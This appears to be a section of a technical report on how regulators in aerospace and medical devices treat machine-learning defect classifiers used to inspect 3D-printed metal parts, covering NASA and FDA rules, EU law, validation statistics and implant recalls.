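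Monitoring could help to find flaws that sampling misses. NASA requires test specimens in every build, but acknowledges that they may not reveal a local or brief loss of control. For class A parts with high structural demand that inspectors cannot fully examine, the contractor must also print and evaluate one extra article for every six flight parts, or ten for a run of 60. If one part in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw, the chance of finding one among those ten is about 1%. Monitoring covers every part, but it detects flaws only as reliably as its detection curve shows.

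Using a classifier on a class A part can also add work. When nondestructive inspection finds cracks, volumetric defects or anything of undetermined source in such a part, NASA wants senior reviewers to decide what to do. Once a monitoring system counts as an inspection, a network that marks many areas "unknown" could send most parts to that review. The contractor should estimate how many areas the network marks "unknown" in a typical part before offering the system for acceptance.

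The companion standard, NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (NASA-STD-6033, 2021), requires contractors to maintain and calibrate monitoring systems to a specification that NASA has approved. The printer manufacturer's instructions may not be enough. Contractors must calibrate the laser and its optics at least every 90 days and other systems at least every 180 days, and must recalibrate after any repair.

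If a calibration result is outside its limits, the contractor must record a nonconformance for every part made since the previous calibration. A factory that prints five parts a week and calibrates its camera every 180 days could have about 130 parts to review. Frequent reference parts would reduce that number by showing roughly when the signal changed.

Updating a printer's software or firmware also cancels the machine's qualification until the contractor rechecks the calibration and the process. It is therefore better to run the classifier on a separate computer that cannot send commands to the printer. Updating the classifier should then be less likely to affect the printer's qualification, though the new version still needs the detection tests described earlier.

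The rule that monitoring cannot replace inspection was issued in April 2021. NASA revalidated the equipment standard without changes on 7 January 2026, and the standard still refers to the same section on monitoring. This suggests that the rule stands but is not conclusive, because an unchanged document would keep its old references. A contractor should confirm which revision its contract cites.

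### The position in 2025 and 2026

Industry guidance is more open than NASA's standard to monitoring as a form of inspection, but just as cautious about present systems. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, updated its *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* in October 2025. According to the guidance, current use is typically limited to passive monitoring and checks after the build. A system may, for example, trigger an extra inspection. The AIA says manufacturers must validate, maintain and qualify monitoring once it is mature enough to serve as an inspection. The FAA took part in the working group, but the conclusions do not necessarily represent its views.

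The AIA doesn't give an acceptable miss rate, but it says manufacturers often qualify inspection techniques with seeded-flaw and probability-of-detection studies. An applicant with such a study is therefore at least using a familiar kind of evidence.

The AIA also calls for a different material qualification study when no inspection method can reliably find a flaw. In practice, the applicant would have to show that the metal is strong enough with those flaws in it. This can work better than a classifier for small, common pores, because ordinary test specimens contain plenty of them. It works poorly for rare, large flaws, as the calculation with 350 bars shows.

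For some parts, a functional test may be enough. The AIA gives the example of a heat exchanger with fins that nobody can inspect. A manufacturer could test it by pressurising it beyond its normal load. However, a steady pressure test gives only limited information about fatigue under repeated loads.

The AIA refers readers seeking technical advice on sensors to ASTM E3353, a guide to optical and thermal monitoring of laser powder bed fusion. An ASTM "standard guide" offers information and options but does not prescribe a course of action. A supplier that says its system follows E3353 has therefore not shown that the system detects flaws of any particular size.

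SAE has been working on more specific advice in ARP7068, which builds on the monitoring taxonomy described earlier. Its development is closely linked to a group that meets at the annual joint workshops of EASA and the FAA. In September 2024, the group's leaders, from the engine companies ITP Aero and MTU, described ARP7068 as a framework for using monitoring data to demonstrate process control and accept the process (Lartategui Atela and Rott, 2024, *Developing a 5 Year Plan to Allow EASA / FAA acceptance*). They hoped to send it to a ballot by the end of that year.

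Regulators at the 2024 meeting wanted properly correlated data and asked the industry to concentrate on more critical parts, where monitoring is most needed. Companies said they could not share their proprietary monitoring technology, though they would share lessons learned and perhaps run a joint demonstration. This slows the collection of evidence, because each company may have to prove the link between monitoring signals and flaws on its own.

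The group also listed questions that it had not answered:

- How far can a manufacturer reduce the number of nondestructive and destructive tests?
- Could it drop mechanical testing completely?
- How much evidence does it need before it reduces other inspections?
- What are the consequences of a false negative?

The last two questions are closely related, and a manufacturer that has measured the classifier's full detection curve can answer both with the zone-by-zone risk calculation described earlier.

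The work has taken longer than planned. When EASA announced the workshop held in Cologne on 21 to 23 October 2025, the group was still working on ARP7068. Its roadmap aims to let monitoring replace or supplement conventional inspection of critical parts, which goes further than NASA's standard allows. A parallel group on fatigue and inspection was writing a paper that covers areas of a part that inspectors cannot reach and how monitoring might help there.

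Even when finished, ARP7068 would be only a recommended practice. SAE also publishes material specifications, which a customer can make binding by citing them in a contract, and the group's five-year plan to 2028 includes a material specification. An applicant who can't wait for that specification has to agree on the requirements directly with the regulator.

None of these documents records a regulator accepting a learned classifier as the only basis for releasing a critical printed part. It may have happened, since companies rarely publish the terms of their approvals. Under NASA-STD-6030, a contractor could not release such a part solely on the basis of a classifier applied to in-process monitoring data unless NASA agreed to an exception.

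### Software that reads X-rays

Regulators already accept X-ray and CT inspection, so a classifier for those images has an easier route to acceptance than in-process monitoring. Its acceptance then depends on how much of the inspector's job the software takes over.

ASTM E3327 is a guide to qualifying and controlling assisted defect recognition in digital X-ray images. In assisted recognition, software marks suspicious areas and a person makes the final decision, whereas in automatic recognition, software accepts or rejects the part and no person needs to look at the image. A manufacturer cannot use a qualification for assisted recognition to justify automatic recognition, because the person may have been catching flaws that the software missed.

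Inspectors are certified under NAS 410, the aerospace standard that sets requirements for training, experience, eyesight and examinations in each inspection method. A level 2 inspector can inspect a part and decide whether it meets the criteria, while a level 3 inspector can also develop and approve procedures. The standard covers only people, so a neural network cannot be certified under it.

An inspector with an X-ray certificate knows how porosity looks in a radiograph but may never have learned when a network tends to fail. The manufacturer should therefore add training on the particular software, including examples of flaws it missed. It can also mix images with known flaws into the inspector's normal work and count how many the inspector finds when the software has marked nothing. If that number falls over time, the inspector has begun to rely on the software, and the combined detection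 rate has probably fallen too.

In-process monitoring fits this system less well. Conventional inspection methods such as penetrant testing and radiography have established training courses and examinations, but reading a stack of layer images does not clearly fall under any of these methods. A manufacturer that wants a person to review the output would have to define what that person needs to know and agree on those requirements with the customer.

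The nuclear industry's ENIQ guidance, described earlier, covers the learned model in more detail than these documents do. ENIQ's general method also usefully divides responsibilities. The plant owner defines the component, the flaws and the detection performance required, the inspection supplier assembles the evidence, and a separate qualification body assesses it.

An aerospace company could copy this arrangement. Its fatigue engineers would set the flaw size for each zone, the classifier's developers would provide the frozen model and its history, and a team that did not train the model would run the blind trial. Separating these roles would make it harder for developers to choose a flaw size that suits their model. ENIQ has no authority over aviation, so the company could use its method to support an application, but the FAA or EASA would still have to accept the result.

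### Do the aviation AI rules reach the factory?

Aviation regulators are also developing rules for AI, but most of this work concerns software on aircraft or in systems such as air traffic control. Defect classifiers are used in the factory, although a defect they miss can end up in a part on an aircraft.

EASA's AI concept paper has the widest scope. Its second issue, from March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning that assists people (level 1) or works with them as part of a team (level 2). EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which includes documented data requirements, independent test data and evidence that the model works on inputs not used in training. The paper's examples include software that looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images of aircraft structures. This is similar to classifying defects in CT scans of printed parts, so a manufacturer can reasonably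 use the paper as a checklist, although it is not law.

In November 2025, EASA followed it with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. The proposal sets out general specifications, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a further step. It does not by itself impose a duty on a factory that uses a classifier.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, focuses on AI in aircraft and their operation. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A frozen defect classifier is learned AI. However, the rules on production quality systems are more relevant to a classifier used in a US factory. They require procedures for controlling manufacturing processes, for inspections and tests, and for inspection and test equipment, whether or not it contains a neural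 network.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI, such as aircraft equipment and ground systems for air traffic. A printed bracket inspected by a classifier is not such a product, because the bracket itself contains no AI.

A manufacturer could therefore face detailed AI requirements for a minor cockpit function and none for the software that inspects a class A part. The ordinary rules still require proof that the part's inspection works, but they give no advice on problems specific to learned models, such as leakage between training and test data or a network that has learned a shortcut. An applicant who voluntarily documents how it addressed these problems gives the regulator evidence to assess and is less likely to have to redo the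 work if later rules cover production.

The classifier's degree of autonomy would also matter under EASA's scheme. Software that marks suspicious areas for an inspector fits level 1, while software that releases parts without human review would probably belong to level 3, advanced automation, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

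## Obtaining acceptance for medical implants

Most printed titanium implants have to join with bone. They include hip cups (the socket half of an artificial hip), spinal cages (spacers that hold two vertebrae apart while bone grows between and fuses them), and plates shaped to fit one patient's skull, jaw or pelvis. Printing suits these parts because it can build solid metal and a porous layer for bone to grow into as a single piece.

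A spinal cage that breaks during surgery can leave fragments near the nerves, and one that breaks later may have to be removed in a second operation. A hip cup that loosens usually has to be replaced. An implant can't be taken out for yearly inspection, and it seldom has a backup part to carry the load if it fails.

The manufacturer also has little control over that load. Orthopedics This Week (2019) quotes warnings from Stryker, a US implant maker, that excess weight or a lot of walking, running or lifting could make its printed Tritanium PL cage fail. A 25% increase in stress cuts the tolerable flaw size in solid titanium by a factor of almost four, according to Murakami's formula.

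### Flaws in a lattice

The porous region is often a lattice of struts, commonly 200 to 500 µm thick, with deliberate gaps between them, so a classifier that treats every void as a flaw is useless. The software has to compare the metal with the intended shape, but printed struts always differ from the drawing, and half-melted powder grains stick to them.

Small flaws also matter more in a strut than in thicker solid metal. A round void 150 µm across removes 25% of the cross-section of a 300 µm strut and raises the average stress in the remaining metal by a third. In a solid bar 10 mm thick, the same void removes about 0.02%.

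The best published detection results do not apply to struts as thin as 300 µm. Snow and colleagues excluded metal within a millimetre of the surface, and every point in such a strut is within 150 µm of a surface. Their cameras also had a practical detection limit of about 300 µm, the full width of the strut.

CT has an advantage here because implants are small. A detector 4,000 pixels wide could cover a 25 mm cage with voxels of about 6 µm, fine enough to show most broken struts. False alarms are the harder problem. If a cage has 2,000 struts and the classifier reports one sound strut in 1,000 as broken, only about 14% of sound cages will pass without a false alarm. To pass 95% of them, the classifier could misreport no more than one sound strut in about 39,000.

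A lattice can often survive a few broken struts, so a rule that rejects a cage for any broken strut may be stricter than necessary. Engineers could instead run mechanical tests on lattices with known breaks, then limit the number of breaks in each zone or forbid adjacent breaks.

### Inspection or process validation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates implants and inspects the factories that make them. Its 2017 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Additive Manufactured Medical Devices*, covers design, powder, printing, finishing and testing. The FDA recommends that manufacturers account for variation within a build, between builds and between machines when they validate the process, and it mentions CT as one way to examine finished parts. The guidance is not binding and does not explain how to validate a machine-learning classifier.

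Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for device makers. According to the FDA's inspection manual, the standard's text now has the force of law. A manufacturer must validate any process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" by later monitoring or measurement.

BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products* compares the ISO wording with the FDA's older rule, which required validation where inspection could not fully verify the result. Because the ISO wording adds "or is not", a factory that could scan every cage but chooses not to must validate its printing process.

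A classifier can therefore serve as inspection of the cage or as monitoring of the process, and the manufacturer's duties differ.

| | Inspection | Process monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This cage has no flaw above the limit | The printer stayed within its validated range |
| Main evidence | A detection curve measured on finished cages | Proof that the signal changes when the process leaves that range |
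| Printing process | Needs validation for anything the inspection cannot verify | Needs validation |
| If the equipment proves faulty | Reassess the cages it has already passed | Investigate the process and the cages built since the last good check |

A manufacturer that uses a classifier should still expect to validate its process. Even with a 99% detection rate, inspection does not fully verify that the metal is free of flaws, and a scan does not measure strength or chemistry. BONEZONE cites the FDA's 1996 position that manufacturers should not rely solely on inspection and testing.

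Validation normally has three stages. Installation qualification checks that the machine and its supplies are set up correctly. Operational qualification runs the process at the extremes of its permitted settings, and performance qualification runs it under normal production conditions. BONEZONE estimates that two operational runs and three performance runs would use almost 300 parts to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence. That total fits five runs of 59 parts each. To support the claim, 59 parts must pass with no failures, by the same arithmetic as the 29-flaw test.

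The classifier requires software validation whether it is used for process control or for monitoring and measurement. BSI's *Expert Commentary on BS EN ISO 13485:2016* explains that the standard covers these uses in different clauses. The validation file should therefore state which use applies.

### A classifier that releases spinal cages

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how to validate production software in proportion to its risk. The guidance is non-binding and explicitly includes machine-learning tools. None of its four long examples is an inspection classifier, so its application to defect classifiers below is an interpretation.

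Suppose a factory makes 20,000 cages a year. Software checks a CT scan of each finished cage for broken struts and voids above the limit, and releases the cages that pass. A person inspects only the rejected ones.

The manufacturer first states the intended use of each software function, because functions in the same program may need different amounts of testing. One program may store scans, plot monthly rejection rates and accept cages. Storing a scan for later review is usually not a high process risk, but the FDA generally treats software as high risk if it accepts or rejects products, such as cages, with little or no human review.

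Human review lowers the risk only if it covers the cages that the software accepts. In one FDA example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The process risk is high if the software also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person does.

The next step is to list reasonably foreseeable failures, even if unlikely. For this system they include a power cut halfway through a scan, missing image slices, a scan filed under the wrong serial number and a cage compared with the wrong design. Each should make the software hold the cage. This can be tested by feeding in the faults, with the expected result written down beforehand. The FDA calls this scripted testing, and it suits high-risk functions.

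Software tests show that the program runs correctly, but a correctly running classifier can still miss a broken strut. The manufacturer therefore also has to measure the detection rate, for which the FDA does not give a target. If a factory makes about 20,000 cages a year and one in 1,000 is defective, a classifier that catches 95% of the defective cages lets through about one a year on average.

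To demonstrate 95% detection with 95% confidence, the classifier could examine 59 independent defective cages and reject all of them. A classifier with a true detection rate of 99% would pass that test only 55% of the time. The defective cages should include the breaks that are hardest to detect, not just obvious missing struts.

The FDA recommends keeping a record of the work. For the cage classifier, it could look like this:

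| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Accept or reject named cage designs from CT scans, with no human review of accepted cages |
| Risk analysis | High process risk, because a missed break could let a cage fail in a patient |
| Testing | Frozen software version, scanner settings, results for every defective and sound cage, and results of the deliberate faults |
| Issues found | Every missed flaw, false alarm and software error, with its cause |
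| Conclusion | Whether the classifier is acceptable, and for which designs and scanners |
| Responsibility | Who tested it and when, and who approved it |

The FDA lets manufacturers build on a software vendor's own testing and accepts that auditing the vendor may not be feasible. However, a vendor's detection curve for solid brackets would be weak evidence of how well the software detects defects in a lattice.

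How the FDA learns about the classifier depends on the implant's approval route. For devices with premarket approval, the strictest route, the manufacturer generally has to submit a 30-day notice before a change in production software that could foreseeably compromise safety. Many printed implants, including Stryker's cage, instead use the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not usually inspect the factory before it clears such a device, so an inspector may first see the classifier's file during a later visit.

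Different rules apply to AI in medical devices. Software that detects a loose hip cup in a patient's X-ray can itself be a device, and its maker needs evidence from patients. FDA guidance from December 2024 also lets makers of such software seek advance authorisation for planned model updates through a predetermined change control plan. The cage classifier examines metal in a factory, so it needs neither its own clearance nor such a plan. The software assurance guidance does not cover device software, and a company that makes both kinds of software should keep the evidence for each separate.

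### The European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), national authorities designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess manufacturers. An implant needs a notified body's certificate before it can carry the CE mark, which allows its sale across the EU. Hip cups are in class III, the highest risk class, as are implants that touch the spinal column, with exceptions for components such as screws, wedges and plates. Because of these exceptions, a maker of spinal cages should agree the class with its notified body early.

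The notified body audits the quality system at least once a year and makes unannounced visits. Manufacturers can use the European version of ISO 13485 to show that they meet most of the quality-system requirements, and much of the US validation file would therefore serve in Europe too. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system, which would probably include replacing human readers of CT scans with a classifier.

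A manufacturer that loses certification for an implant may have to stop selling it. MedTech Dive reports that a notified body temporarily suspended certification of NuVasive's MAGEC and Precice implants, and the company suspended sales in countries that require the CE mark. The case did not concern additive manufacturing.

The cage classifier is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). For medical devices, AI is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The classifier stays in the factory and is not a component of the cage. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the Act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health, so the manufacturer should record its reasoning.

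The answer could change if managers used the classifier's results to evaluate individual machine operators, because the Act's high-risk category for managing workers could then apply. The machinery rules could apply to a model that protects people from the printer itself, for example by stopping the laser when a door opens.

The Act originally applied its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as worker evaluation, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and the Council took up the proposal in 2026, so manufacturers should check the latest consolidated text for the current dates.

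### Implants made for one patient

A plate designed from one patient's scan has no batch to sample. The factory can't cut up the plate it will deliver, and it can't print 300 copies to validate the process. According to BONEZONE, 100% inspection is the logical choice when volumes are this low. Inspecting every part makes a classifier attractive, but its errors are harder to discover with so few parts.

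US law distinguishes patient-matched devices from custom ones. For a patient-matched implant, a manufacturer can obtain clearance for a range of shapes, with limits on features such as length, thickness and hole position, and then match each implant to its patient within that range. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, matching an implant to a patient does not by itself make it a custom device. The custom exemption covers only rare cases and at most five units a year of a particular type, and the manufacturer must still follow the quality system rules.

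Europe also has a separate route for custom-made devices, but it excludes devices mass-produced by industrial processes, even if they are made to a written prescription. Since 26 May 2026, makers of class III custom-made implants have needed a notified body's certificate for their quality system.

For patient-matched parts, the manufacturer can validate the printing process on the extremes of the permitted range, such as the thinnest plate and the longest overhang. The classifier's test should cover the same extremes, using implant designs that were not used in training.

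Some factories might print a twin of each implant and cut it open for inspection. This can reveal a wrong setting or bad powder, which would affect both, but it is little use for detecting flaws caused by random spatter. If spatter independently leaves a dangerous flaw in 1% of implants, the delivered implant still has a 1% chance of such a flaw even when its twin is clean.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall My3D Personalized Solutions Humeral Cup* (2025) describes a custom shoulder component that Onkos Surgical released without its required inspections. The company phoned the only customer who had received it on 20 May 2025 and had the part back two days later. The record does not state how the part was made, but the release system for printed implants should block shipment of any part, including a one-off, that has no inspection result.

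### Recalls and published detection tests

Public records contain little evidence of implants failing because of printing flaws. The best-known recall of a printed implant is Stryker's. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Tritanium Posterior Lumbar (PL) cage* (2018), the company recalled 28,461 units after reports that cages had fractured during and after surgery. Stryker changed the surgical instructions but not the cage. The FDA lists the cause as under investigation by the company.

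Some surgeons doubted that surgical technique was to blame. Orthopedics This Week quotes one who pushed the cage halfway in by hand, tapped it the rest of the way, and then found that a third of it had broken off and other parts had crumbled. The lattice design may have been too weak for hammering, the surgeon may have used too much force at a bad angle, or the struts may have had flaws. Sectioning the fragments could help distinguish between these causes, but neither the recall record nor the article reports that anyone did this.

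Orthopedics This Week found 43 reports in the FDA's database about all manufacturers' printed lumbar cages between April 2016 and December 2018. It cites critics who believe that the database captures only 5% to 20% of incidents because reporting is voluntary, which would mean 215 to 860 incidents. Reporting is voluntary for surgeons, but manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about. Dividing the 43 reports by Stryker's 28,461 units would not give a failure rate, because the reports include other makers' cages and some of Stryker's units were still on the shelf.

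Breakage is also reported fairly often for lumbar cages in general, printed or not. Orthopedics This Week counted 2,395 problem reports for 200 comparable devices from 2004 to early 2019, and 705 of those reports mentioned breakage.

A more recent recall involved a problem that a flaw classifier would not catch. The FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall Custom Made Device* (2026) reports that Paragon 28 recalled a single foot implant in July 2026 because its oxygen content exceeded the limit. Excess oxygen can make the metal less ductile. The record does not state whether the company printed the implant, but titanium powder can pick up oxygen with reuse. A printed part with too much oxygen could look perfect in a CT scan, so detecting the excess would require a chemical test.

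*Investigation and analysis of four countries' recalls of osteosynthesis implants* counted 315 recalls of fracture-fixation implants and 286 of joint replacements in China, the United States, Canada and Australia between 2011 and mid-2021. These totals cover implants made by any method, so they cannot show how often 3D printing was at fault.

Published tests of learned inspection on implants are just as scarce. The Dublin controller described earlier used data from spinal cages, but its developers did not measure missed flaws. There appears to be no published a90/95 for a learned classifier on a printed implant, and none for broken struts in a titanium lattice. A manufacturer that wants to release cages using a learned classifier will have to produce that evidence itself.
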